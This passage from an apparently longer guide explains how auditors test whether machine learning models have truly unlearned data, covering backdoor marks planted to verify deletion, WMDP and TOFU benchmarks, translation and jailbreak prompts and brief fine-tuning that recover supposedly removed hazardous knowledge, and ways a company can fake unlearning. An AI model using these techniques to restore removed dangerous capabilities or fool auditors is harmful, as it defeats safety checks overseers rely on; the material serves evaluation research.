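1. Before uploading her pictures, the user secretly chooses a pattern, such as four particular pixels set to white, and a wrong label. She adds the pattern to about half of the pictures and gives those the wrong label.
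2. The service trains on her data, and the model learns to give the wrong label whenever the pattern appears.
3. She sends the model some new pictures with the pattern, to confirm that the mark works.
4. She asks the company to delete her data. Afterwards she sends more marked pictures and counts how many get the wrong label.

This kind of hidden trigger is called a backdoor, and attackers use the same technique to sabotage models. Here only the user knows the trigger, and in the researchers' tests the backdoor had little effect on the model's accuracy for everyone else.

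If the company has deleted the user's data, the model gives each marked picture the chosen wrong label with a low probability *q*, through ordinary mistakes. If it hasn't, the probability is a much higher *p*. The user accuses the company only if the number of marked pictures with that label reaches a threshold, which she sets high enough to make a false accusation unlikely.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, Sommer and colleagues measured *q* = 7.75% and *p* = 95.67%. Suppose the user sends 30 marked pictures and accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of accusing an honest company. With *q* = 7.75%, the chance of nine or more wrong labels is about 0.03%, and the chance of eight or more is about 0.16%, so she sets the threshold at nine. A company that kept her data would escape only if at most eight of the 30 pictures got the wrong label:

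Pr(escape) = Σ C(30, *k*) × 0.9567^*k* × 0.0433^(30−*k*), for *k* from 0 to 8

This comes to about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. Membership inference with the same number of pictures and the same risk of a false accusation would have missed the undeleted data about 95% of the time.

The 4 × 10⁻²⁴ figure is based on average values of *p* and *q*, but these values vary between users. When the researchers accounted for this, a single user on CIFAR-10 failed to catch a cheating company 3.8% of the time. Some users also risked accusing an honest company because another user happened to choose a similar pattern and the same label. Users can greatly reduce both problems by pooling their results. With three users, the chance of missing a cheating company fell below 1 in 100,000.

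A company can try to remove the marks without deleting the data. The best of three defences tested reduced *p* to 59%, and 30 pictures were still enough to keep the company's chance of escaping detection below 1 in 1,000. But in a simulation where the company found and discarded 70% of the marked pictures, *p* fell to 25% and the company would have escaped detection about 80% of the time. The user must also query the model anonymously, because a company that recognises her could answer from a special model that excludes only her data.

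A more serious limitation is that the test tracks the marked pictures, but the user cares about the unmarked ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SMS* that approximate unlearning can erase the marks much faster than it erases genuine samples. If the company says it retrained from scratch without her data, a vanished mark is good evidence of deletion, since retraining would remove her marked and unmarked pictures together. It is much weaker evidence if the company says it used an approximate method. Their alternative hides a mark in the genuine samples without changing the labels, but it works only if the company trains its model in a special way.

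Text can also be marked. Xue and colleagues describe WaterDrum, which adds a hidden watermark to the training text. A language model trained on that text produces output with a detectable trace of the watermark, and the trace should disappear after successful unlearning. The owner of the text checks for the trace with a private key.

Few people will mark their photos in case they later want a company to delete them, but a regulator could organise volunteers to do so. Sommer and colleagues suggest that the FTC recruit volunteers to plant marked photos with a company such as Clearview AI, which runs a facial recognition service. This would test whether the company generally honours deletion requests, provided that it can't tell the volunteers from other users.

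### Methods that need no mark

Several later methods work with data that nobody marked in advance. *TAPE* (2025) compares the model's outputs before and after unlearning. An auditor therefore needs access to the old model or a record of its answers, which she should save before anyone submits the deletion request. *SMI* estimates what share of the forget set the model still responds to as it does to training data. It trains no comparison models, so it needs much less compute than the test that Hayes and colleagues recommend, and it gives a range of uncertainty with each result.

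Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *EVE*, put the mark in the deletion request. The user slightly alters the copies of the pictures that she submits for unlearning, so that unlearning them will also make the model misclassify certain other pictures that it previously classified correctly. If the model's answers on those other pictures change, she has evidence that the company processed her request.

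This works only if the company runs an unlearning method that the user knows about, and runs it on the copies she sent. If the company instead found the original pictures in its own files and retrained without them, it would have done a better job, but the expected change might not appear. The absence of that change is therefore weak evidence of cheating unless both sides agreed on the procedure beforehand.

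### When the company tries to pass without unlearning

All of these tests depend to some extent on what the company lets the auditor see. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) divided the verification methods of the time into two types and designed two ways for a dishonest company to pass them while keeping the information. Together, the two ways of cheating defeated both types of method, a result the researchers supported with mathematical analysis and experiments on real datasets.

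Checks can still be useful despite this result. Most failed unlearning probably comes from methods that don't work as well as their developers hoped, and an honest developer has no reason to build a model that fools the auditor. But a company that wants to keep valuable data does have a reason, so a clean test result from that company is much weaker evidence.

Ye and colleagues have since reported that their June audit held up against attempts to fake unlearning. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) showed that a company can forge the outputs that many tests rely on, and proposed checking the model's internal activity instead. Other researchers have developed cryptographic proofs that a company ran the unlearning procedure.

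*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) instead proposes building evidence of deletion into the model. It tested eleven existing methods, and none could forget the chosen data, keep the model useful, resist membership inference and give users a clear sign of deletion all at once. Its own method adds a signal after unlearning that distinguishes forgotten samples from retained ones. Auditors with internal access can read the signal, but ordinary users can't, which keeps them from learning whose data the company deleted. Because the company adds the signal in a separate step, an auditor would want to know what stops it from adding the signal without unlearning anything.

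Better tests can also harm the people whose data remains in the model by exposing information about them. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, considered a company that carries out only part of the required change to the weights, and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about other people's records. They proved that, for convex models, an auditor who relies only on queries can't detect this incomplete unlearning without also learning something about who is still in the training data. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but their experiments found the same trade-off there. The company can therefore fairly ask for limits on the number of queries and on how the auditor uses the answers.

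## Questioning a model about knowledge it is said to have lost

When a developer says that a model has unlearned a whole subject, such as how to make viruses more dangerous, the auditor rarely has a list of records to test. Instead, the auditor gives the model two exams. The model should score low on the exam covering the removed subject and about the same as before on the exam covering general ability.

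### Two standard question sets

The usual test for dangerous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), published by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The published version has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Because a public list of questions about building weapons would help people build them, Li, Pan and colleagues asked experts to write questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. They then removed anything sensitive or export-controlled.

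Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. To check general ability, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 school and professional subjects, and MT-Bench, which scores conversation. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP and MMLU scores to evaluate its unlearning method.

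*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), is designed for a different kind of claim, that a model has forgotten a private person whom its training data mentions only once or twice. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, all generated with GPT-4. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. The reference model also takes little compute to make, since the researcher only has to fine-tune a fresh copy on the authors it should keep.

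TOFU then compares how probable the model finds right and wrong answers:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded right answer

TOFU adjusts the probability of each answer for its length, then divides the average for the wrong answers by the value for the right one. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the right one gets 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, so the model still gives the right answer a higher probability, even if it never produces that answer. A statistical test compares the ratios for all the forgotten questions with those of the reference model. TOFU also tests the model on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, to measure any damage to other knowledge.

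None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried worked well. TOFU has since become the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025). But a method's success at removing a few facts that a model has just learned is weak evidence that it can remove knowledge of virology, which a model learns from thousands of documents.

### Reading a score against chance

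A model that knows nothing about a subject should still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. The biology part of WMDP has about 1,270 questions. The standard error, which measures how much a guesser's score varies by luck, is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,270) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points

A score of 26% is less than one standard error above chance and is consistent with guessing. A score of 29% is more than three standard errors above chance, and a guesser would do that well only about once in 2,000 attempts.

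Even a model that scores 26% may still know some of the answers. If it knows a fraction *k* of them and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Allowing for luck, a model that scores 26% could know up to about 4.5% of the answers, or nearly 60 questions.

A model that produces nonsense also scores at chance, or lower if it fails to pick an option, so the general ability exam is essential. A score far below 25% usually means that the model is refusing, breaking down or avoiding the right answer, not that it has unlearned especially thoroughly. A model needs some knowledge to avoid right answers consistently.

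### The model that was supposed to forget Harry Potter

In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a language model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, forget the Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned it on text in which generic words replaced the books' special terms. They then asked it to continue passages about Harry Potter and had GPT-4 rate how familiar the model seemed with the books. Its familiarity score was 77% lower than the original model's.

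Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, examined the same model in eight ways:

| Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask in Spanish and Russian | Familiarity stayed below the original model's, but the original also did badly |
| Use jailbreak prompts | Familiarity rose modestly |
| Supply the opening lines of the first book, or a summary | Familiarity rose |
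| Fine-tune on extracts from the books | With 8,000 sentences, familiarity came close to the original's |
| Ask trivia questions | The model did about as well as the original |
| Look for answers in its internal activity | Easy answers were as detectable as in the original |
| Tell the original model to act as if it didn't know the books | Familiarity fell, but less than after unlearning |
| Ask about related subjects | Familiarity with English mythology and the making of the films also fell |

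The trivia result is the most damaging to the claim that the knowledge was removed. On short-answer questions the unlearned model did slightly better than the original, and on two-choice questions the gap was small. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the familiarity score made the unlearning method look more effective than it was. A model had to use the books' special terms to score highly, and the fine-tuning had taught this one to avoid them.

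The unlearning did have an effect. The model's familiarity with the Harry Potter books stayed below the original model's in every language and under every prompt. Unlearning also worked better than telling a model to pretend not to know the books. It would have been accurate to say the model had become much less likely to write about Harry Potter, but not that it had forgotten the books.

### Small changes to the question

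An auditor can often extract more knowledge from an unlearned model without special access. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, applied two unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. One method, LLMU, trains the model to do worse on the forget set. The other, RMU, comes from the WMDP project and scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text on the removed subject. Scores on the removed subjects fell from as high as 71% to below 20%.

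Doshi and Stickland then reworded the questions, translated them, removed technical terms or put five answered questions from another subject before them. On WMDP's biology questions, the score of the Llama model treated with LLMU rose from 3.0% to 37.4% when they asked in Hindi. The Hindi score is about ten standard errors above chance but far below the original model's 71.0%. In a separate test on general biology, adding five answered chemistry questions raised the score with LLMU from 11.7% to 39.6%.

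The study's most dramatic figure is easier to misread. Translation into Farsi raised one cybersecurity score by 1,750%, but only from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below chance. The better evidence is how often the model was right when it answered at all. By that measure it scored 51.4% before the translation and 46.8% after it, and the original model scored 46.6%. These figures imply that the unlearned model had been answering only about 2% of the questions, and that asking in Farsi raised this to 38%. It had mostly stopped answering, and the translation partly undid that. (A model may answer only the questions it finds easiest, so accuracy among answered questions can overstate what it knows.)

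Doshi and Stickland report the best result from many prompts, and if an auditor tries enough prompts, one will beat chance by luck. One Zephyr model scored 29.3% in Hindi. Guessing would score that high on a single attempt about once in 5,000 times, and at least once in 20 attempts about once in 250 times. The score is therefore still good evidence that the model did better than chance, but a best score of 27.5% would not be.

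The study also shows why one test of general ability isn't enough. The researchers looked for versions that scored above 50% on MMLU and above 5 out of 10 on MT-Bench. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts ordinary text well. After unlearning biology with LLMU, Zephyr could still choose answers in an exam, but its perplexity on ordinary web pages had risen from 7.9 to about 2 billion.

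### Testing a model that uses tools

Many models now work as agents, which carry out a task in steps and use tools such as search engines and databases. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning still works in agents. They invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and marked 1,000 of them for forgetting. For each test they put the facts in only one place: the model's weights, its prompt, a collection of text it could search, or a database.

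The agent then answered questions about these people. The researchers counted a leak if the secret appeared in any of six places: the agent's written reasoning, its requests to tools, the tools' replies, its search results, its final answer, or a summary they asked for afterwards.

The summary made a large difference when the facts were in the weights. Before any unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B's final answers revealed the secret on 15.2% of questions. Including the summary raised this to 68.2%, and raised the rate for Qwen3.5-9B from 19.5% to 65.0%. Part of the gap comes from runs that broke down before reaching a final answer, which count as non-leaks in the final-answer figures. Even so, an auditor who reads only final answers could miss most of what an agent will reveal.

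Yu and colleagues tested thirteen unlearning methods. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B when the facts were stored in its weights. "Secret exposed" is the average share of the secret's words that appeared in the most revealing place. Even a reference model scores about 7%, because some words overlap by chance.

| Method | What it does | Secret exposed | Runs that broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
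| No unlearning | | 75–77% | 45–46% |
| Reference model | Never trains on the secrets | 7% | 63% |
| O3 | Switches off part of the model for questions about protected people | 0% | 34% |
| ECO | Scrambles a protected name before the model processes it | 9% | 38% |
| Cha | Retrains a small add-on to the model | 35% | 46% |
| NPO | Trains the model away from its old answers | 39% | 31% |
| NPO+KL | Does the same but penalises changes to other answers | 59% | 45% |
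| StaR | Filters revealing steps out of the written reasoning | 62% | 43% |
| RepE | Subtracts a pattern from the internal activity | 75% | 28% |
| LEACE | Tries to erase a pattern from the internal activity | 75% | 46% |
| IDK | Trains the model to say "I don't know" | 7% | 98% |
| R-LACE | Removes several patterns from the internal activity | 2% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | Trains against the secrets and for the other facts | 0% | 94% |
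| Gradient ascent | Trains against the secrets only | 0% | 100% |
| MLP-probe | Pushes the internal activity away from the secrets | 0% | 100% |

Eleven of the thirteen methods failed. RepE and LEACE changed almost nothing, and StaR and the two versions of NPO left much of the secret exposed. Cha reduced leaks but also damaged knowledge the model should have kept. The share of questions on which it revealed the other people's details, which it was meant to retain, fell from 73.7% to 18.3%. The last five methods in the table have very low leak rates only because the agent had nearly stopped working.

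A simple four-option test revealed knowledge in the IDK model that the agent test had missed. The model still picked the right fact 95% of the time, compared with 100% before unlearning. The reference model scored 11%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so a model that lacks the knowledge doesn't always score at chance. An auditor who has a reference model should compare against its score rather than chance.

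O3 and ECO succeeded, but both only suppress the secrets, which stay in the model. They detect questions about protected people and block the normal response. Both also had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers specified exactly which questions to block. When O3's detector was right only half the time, the agent leaked the secret on 34.8% of questions.

When the facts were in searchable text or a database, most of ECO's answers gave someone else's true details, which K-Bench counted as successful forgetting. Counting these answers as exposure only when the other person was also supposed to be forgotten roughly doubled the rate, to between 11% and 16%.

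StaR shows that a system can still retrieve a secret when its final answer leaves it out. With the facts in a database, StaR cut leaks in Llama's final answers from 83.2% to 46.3%, but the database's replies still contained the secret on 85.7% of questions, about the same as before. How much this matters depends on whether the product shows users the tools' replies, and many don't. The proper remedy is to delete the database record, since no change to the weights could remove it. A test of the weights alone, such as TOFU, wouldn't find the record.

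In a separate comparison, Yu and colleagues tested twenty published methods designed to remove facts from a model itself and found none that demonstrably did so. FLAT performed best on Llama, RMU on Mistral-7B and LoKU on Qwen, so a good result on one model is little evidence of how a method will perform on another.

Sixteen of the twenty methods broke the agent on Llama by the benchmark's rule, compared with eleven on Mistral and five on Qwen. The Llama figure somewhat overstates the damage, because the rule sets the limit at 50% of runs and the untreated agent already broke down on 50.5%. Two of the sixteen methods raised that rate by less than eight percentage points. The researchers also adapted many of the methods and trained them on plain questions and answers, which probably contributed to the breakdowns. K-Bench is good evidence that these methods don't carry over to agents without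 further work, but it doesn't refute the results their inventors reported elsewhere.

### Erasing a concept from an image generator

Developers also try to erase concepts from image generators, such as a celebrity's face, an artist's style or nudity. The obvious test is to ask for the concept by name. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) also used descriptions, such as a loyal companion with a wagging tail instead of a dog. It tested five erasure methods on versions of Stable Diffusion, using 206 concepts. Image-recognition programs checked for the concept in 30 images generated from each prompt.

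For everyday objects, MACE was the most effective method when the prompt used the object's name. The object appeared in 1.4% of images, compared with 94.3% for the original model. With long descriptions, it appeared in 29.5% of images, compared with 76.8% for the original. MACE therefore prevented nearly all the images of the object when the prompt named it, but only about three-fifths when the prompt described it at length.

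That comparison with the original model is essential. Descriptions of celebrities almost never produced the right face after erasure, but they rarely did with the original model either, so the test could hardly have detected a failed erasure.

The results were worst for the category that includes sexual images, self-harm and hate. With long descriptions, the original model produced such content in 39.4% of images. MACE reduced this to 34.5%, and the best of the five methods reduced it to 29.3%. A developer who tested the models using only the names of these concepts would have greatly overestimated how much the methods had removed.

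Erasure also damaged similar concepts. For example, erasing bicycles made the model worse at drawing motorbikes. After MACE erased an object, the model drew unrelated objects correctly 91.6% of the time but similar ones only 79.4%. The original model drew both correctly about 94% of the time.

*M-ErasureBench* (2025) tested image models with prompts automatically optimised to bring back an erased concept. With ordinary prompts, the erasure method ESD cut the share of images showing the concept from 96.1% to 26.5%, but optimised prompts raised it to 66.7%. With another method, Receler, the share stayed at about 15% for both kinds of prompt because Receler's training had included such attacks. Auditors should report results from optimised prompts separately, since a heavily optimised prompt can itself supply some of the missing information.

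### A checklist for questioning a model

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) survey the field and conclude that tests such as TOFU and WMDP measure suppression well but can't certify removal. Asking a wider range of questions still makes it much harder for a weak unlearning method to pass. The auditor should also put every question to the base model, and to a reference model if there is one.

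1. **Paraphrases.** Ask for each fact in several ways, including wordings the developer hasn't seen. Don't count a multiple-choice fact as known just because one wording succeeds: someone who guesses independently five times has a 76% chance of being right at least once.
2. **Other languages.** Choose languages in which the base model can answer the questions. If it can't, a wrong answer from the unlearned model means nothing.
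3. **Open answers.** Ask some questions without options, so that lucky guesses are rare. Record wrong answers, refusals and nonsense separately, because only the first of these looks like ignorance.
4. **Multi-step tasks.** Give the model the tools it will have in the real product and read everything it writes, including a summary at the end. For a dangerous subject, use harmless tasks that need the same kind of knowledge.
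5. **Related facts.** Ask about things that follow from the removed knowledge. A model that has lost an author's birthplace shouldn't be able to name the river that runs through the author's home town.
6. **Harmless neighbouring subjects.** If the developer removed dangerous virology, test ordinary biology and medicine on their own. If a model's score halves from 70% to 35% in one of MMLU's 57 subjects, its average falls by only 0.6 points, so the overall score can easily hide the damage.

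## Fine-tuning a model briefly to see whether removed knowledge returns

Paraphrasing or translating a question sometimes recovers an answer that an unlearned model no longer gives to the original wording, but an auditor can't try every wording. If she can fine-tune the model, she can also run a relearning test, in which she trains it a little more and then asks the questions again.

The meaning of a recovered score depends on what the extra training contains. Suppose a model has unlearned virology and scores 25% on a four-option virology exam, the same as guessing. An auditor trains it briefly on general biology, and its score jumps to 60%. The general biology material doesn't contain the virology answers, so the model probably still had them and the training made them accessible again. If she had used a virology textbook, the same jump would be much weaker evidence that the knowledge had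 remained, because the model could have learned the answers from the book. The Harry Potter model's recovery has this problem, because the fine-tuning used extracts from the books.

### The recovery fraction

The recovery fraction is the share of the lost performance that the test brings back:

recovery fraction = (score after relearning − unlearned score) ÷ (base score − unlearned score)

If the base model scored 70% on the virology exam, the fraction is (60 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25), or 0.78. A fraction of 0 means nothing came back, and 1 means everything did.

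The recovery fraction is misleading when unlearning has barely lowered the score. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which adding random noise to the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model reduced its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only from 58.3% to 56.2%. After a round of harmless fine-tuning, the score was 53.5%. The model had forgotten almost nothing before the fine-tuning, yet the recovery fraction is −129%, which would normally suggest that unlearning had worked very well. An auditor should therefore always report the three scores along with the fraction.

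### Eight unlearning methods and eleven ways to undo them

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these comparisons in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn the biology that WMDP tests, then tried eleven techniques for recovering the knowledge. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six changed the model's weights or internal activity.

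The table gives the results for three of the methods. Representation rerouting trains the model to respond to dangerous text with very different internal activity than before. RMU, described earlier, scrambles that activity. TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) trains the model to withstand later fine-tuning. The recovery fractions use the best result from changing the model, and fluency is the MT-Bench conversation score on a scale from 0 to 1.

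| Method | Score after unlearning | After the best prompt technique | After the best change to the model | Recovery fraction | Fluency after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 91% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 70% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 19% | 0.12 |

For representation rerouting, the calculation is (0.66 − 0.26) ÷ (0.70 − 0.26) = 0.91. This method had the best overall result before the tests, with a score near chance on the dangerous questions and almost no loss of general ability. The best of the five prompt techniques brought back only 5% of the knowledge the model had lost, so an auditor who could only ask questions would have passed it.

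TAR is the only one of the eight methods that kept most of the knowledge from coming back, but it badly damaged the model. The fluency score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, so the model could barely hold a conversation and nobody would release it. This damage doesn't fully explain the resistance. Gradient difference, which trains against the forget set and for the retain set, left the model just as incoherent, with a fluency score of 0.13, but fine-tuning restored 93% of the lost performance.

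For the four remaining methods, the recovery fraction was between 84% and 102%. It can exceed 100% because the extra training may also improve the base model, which rose from 0.70 to 0.71 here. Comparing against the base model's score after the same training would correct for this.

Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning could undo the effects of leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. A step is one adjustment of the model's weights after it processes a small batch of examples. By comparison, training a language model from scratch takes many thousands of steps.

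The 91% still doesn't prove that all of this knowledge had been in the weights. The fine-tuning data consisted of biology papers, some of them from the forget set, so the model may have learned a few answers from that data. That possibility matters a great deal if the claim is that the knowledge is gone, but it hardly matters for a developer who plans to publish the weights, because anyone could do the same training and get a model that scores 0.66.

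The test is also useful for models whose weights stay secret. In these experiments, fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt technique did, and the two results tended to be correlated. So if fine-tuning brings back little, a new jailbreak probably won't bring back much either. The experiments used versions of a single small model, so this is only a reasonable rule of thumb.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

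Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates returning knowledge from new learning. They began with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dates from 1949, and a model that learned that date and then unlearned it. If unlearning truly removes the fact, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two worlds the model came from. Write *Y* for the true answer, *θ* for the weights after training and *U(θ)* for the weights after unlearning. Then the condition is

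*I*(*U(θ)*; *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so they approximated it as follows:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Split the facts at random into five parts, and retrain the model on four.
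4. Test it on the fifth.

If retraining a model on the date a treaty was signed also restores its removed knowledge of when an unrelated bridge opened, the bridge's date was still in the weights. The model couldn't have inferred that date from the treaty's.

The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods and three collections of facts that the model had learned in its original training. The retrained models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy whenever unlearning had left other abilities nearly intact. Even when the unlearning method RMU was applied so strongly that the model's score on other material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

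Deeb and Roger's 88% is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Unlike a recovery fraction, it doesn't subtract what the unlearned model could already do. Suppose the original model scores 70% both before and after retraining, while the unlearned model scores 25% before and 62% after. Their measure gives 62 ÷ 70, or 89%, but the recovery fraction is (62 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25), or 82%. If retraining had recovered nothing, their measure would still give 36%. The finding still holds after this correction, but the 88% isn't directly comparable to the 91% in the table above.

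Results differed for one group of facts, which Deeb and Roger made by pairing invented names with random birth years. They fine-tuned the model on these facts and then made it unlearn them. RMU failed again, but the measure stayed below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge superficially, which makes it easier to remove. This adds to the doubts about results on TOFU, because models also learn about its invented authors through fine-tuning. The evidence comes from one dataset, so it justifies caution but doesn't settle the question.

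Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test has limits. A model might hide each fact in a different way, and then retraining on some facts would not reveal the others. Sets of truly independent facts are also hard to build. The test doesn't work for skills, because nobody can divide a skill such as writing code into unrelated halves.

### When the test supplies the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many such tests may teach the model the knowledge they are meant to detect. Among the results they question is one by Jakub Łucki and colleagues, in which an RMU model's score on WMDP's biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after fine-tuning on just five examples from the retain set. The base model scored 64.4%, so the recovery fraction is 94%. Shankar and colleagues describe a similar result with ten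 unrelated examples.

Their first argument concerns prompts. Łucki's group also used a computer search to find a string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that raised an unlearned model's score to about 55% when placed before each question. Each token is a choice from about 32,000, so the string can carry

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing among four options takes two bits, and the exam has about 1,300 questions, so Feng and colleagues estimate that the correct answers amount to

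1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

The string is therefore long enough, in principle, to contain every answer the model got right. Fine-tuning can change billions of weights, so it can store far more information than the string.

But having room for the answers doesn't mean the string contained them. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had little opportunity to include answers to the rest. To support their hypothesis, Feng and colleagues trained a small model until it had memorised the exam, then used that model and seven questions to search for a string. The string raised the score of an ordinary copy, which had never seen the exam, from 39.9% to 53.8%. This makes it plausible that a prompt can supply answers. It isn't conclusive, because the string might instead have helped the ordinary copy use what it already knew, and Łucki's group didn't search on a model that had memorised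 the exam.

The second argument is stronger and applies directly to fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and gave them to Phi-1.5, a model released before those authors were invented. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Its score on the new questions rose significantly, even though facts about one invented author don't help answer questions about another. The model must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written.

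WMDP has patterns of this kind too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions. For a model that fell from 70% to 26%, learning this trick alone would produce a recovery fraction of 45% without recovering any biology. This wouldn't fully explain Łucki's 62.4%, although a combination of tricks might. It also can't explain the dates in Deeb and Roger's test, because those answers are all years, so they have the same length.

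Their third argument is that the results depend on question format. A program can grade a multiple-choice question by checking which letter the model gives the highest probability, or by comparing the probabilities of the full answers. After relearning, the unlearned models regained the base model's accuracy when graded by letter but not when graded by full answer, especially after unlearning with NPO, which trains a model away from its old answers. With a prompt found by search, one model scored 53.9% by letter but only 26.3%, barely above chance, when it had to write the answer. Relearning also took fewer examples when they had the same format as the unlearning data, so an auditor who doesn't know that format may underestimate how much knowledge remains.

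These arguments show that a high score after relearning has more than one possible explanation, but they don't show that any of the unlearning methods worked. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state how much information their test could have introduced and report results in several formats. For a claim about a chatbot, written answers are the most relevant format, since that's what its users get.

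### Comparing learning curves with a reference model

The best answer to the objection is to run exactly the same test on a reference model that was never trained on the forget set. Any improvement in that model comes from the test itself, including any tricks it learns there. If the unlearned model improves much more, the difference is evidence that unlearning left knowledge behind.

Deeb and Roger did a version of this with their random birthdays. After the same retraining, a model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. That was the best of several attempts on a few hundred questions, so even this small rise may be partly luck. For these facts, at least, the retraining itself taught the model almost nothing.

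Chen and colleagues followed whole learning curves for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with a forget set containing a tenth of TOFU's authors. They measured extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer someone must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. It is 1 if the model can produce the whole answer without being given any of it, and close to 0 if it can complete hardly any of the answer. They tested RMU, NPO and their own method, forget–retain pruning (FRP), which sets to zero the weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set.

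| Passes over the relearning data | Reference model | FRP | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The relearning data here included the forgotten answers, so any model would eventually learn them. The reference model had reached 0.37 by the tenth pass, and without that comparison an auditor would have attributed all of FRP's 0.75 to failed unlearning. But the unlearned models learned faster than the reference model from the start. RMU showed this most clearly, since it began with the lowest figure in the table and had the highest after one pass.

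The whole curve is more informative than any single point on it. After one pass, FRP and NPO are both close to the reference model, and only the later passes show how much more easily they relearned the answers.

### When the test is too weak

In the same study, Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the test by changing the size of the weight updates. The smallest updates raised RMU's extraction strength only from 0.035 to 0.047, still below the reference model's 0.062. An auditor who stopped there would have concluded that RMU worked perfectly. Doubling the size of the updates raised the figure to 0.461, and doubling it again raised it to 0.611. With updates twenty times the smallest size, it fell back to 0.134, but only because the training had badly damaged every model, including the reference.

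The choice of training algorithm made as much difference. With two of the five they tried, the unlearned models stayed close to where they had started, and a third ruined the models' general ability. The choice of data mattered too. Fine-tuning this RMU model on the retain set alone left it at 0.039, and the forget set alone left it at 0.038, but both together produced the 0.461. (Part of that difference may come from the amount of training, since the combined set is larger.)

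A developer can therefore pass a relearning test by fine-tuning too lightly, on purpose or by accident. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by discarding any setting in which no unlearned model recovered by at least 0.10. That works for comparing several methods when at least one is known to fail. An auditor with a single model needs another way to tell whether the knowledge is gone or the test was too weak to recover it.

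An evaluator can check a fine-tuning test by running it on a model known to still have the knowledge. Deeb and Roger built one by teaching a model invented birthdays, training only the first half of its layers. They then trained only the second half to withhold some of the birthdays. The first half still held the facts, but the model scored 35% on the withheld birthdays, against 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the withheld birthdays quickly raised its score on the rest to 83%. If a test can't recover facts from a model like this one, evaluators shouldn't use it to conclude that another model's knowledge has been removed.

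A model may also resist relearning because it can't learn anything new, which would make it useless to a customer who wants to adapt it to her own business. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) therefore measures both whether the removed knowledge returns during further fine-tuning and whether the model can still learn new tasks.

A sound test thus puts several models through identical training:

| Model | What should happen |
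|---|---|
| Base model | Its score sets the ceiling |
| A model that knows the facts but withholds them | The facts come back; otherwise the test is too weak |
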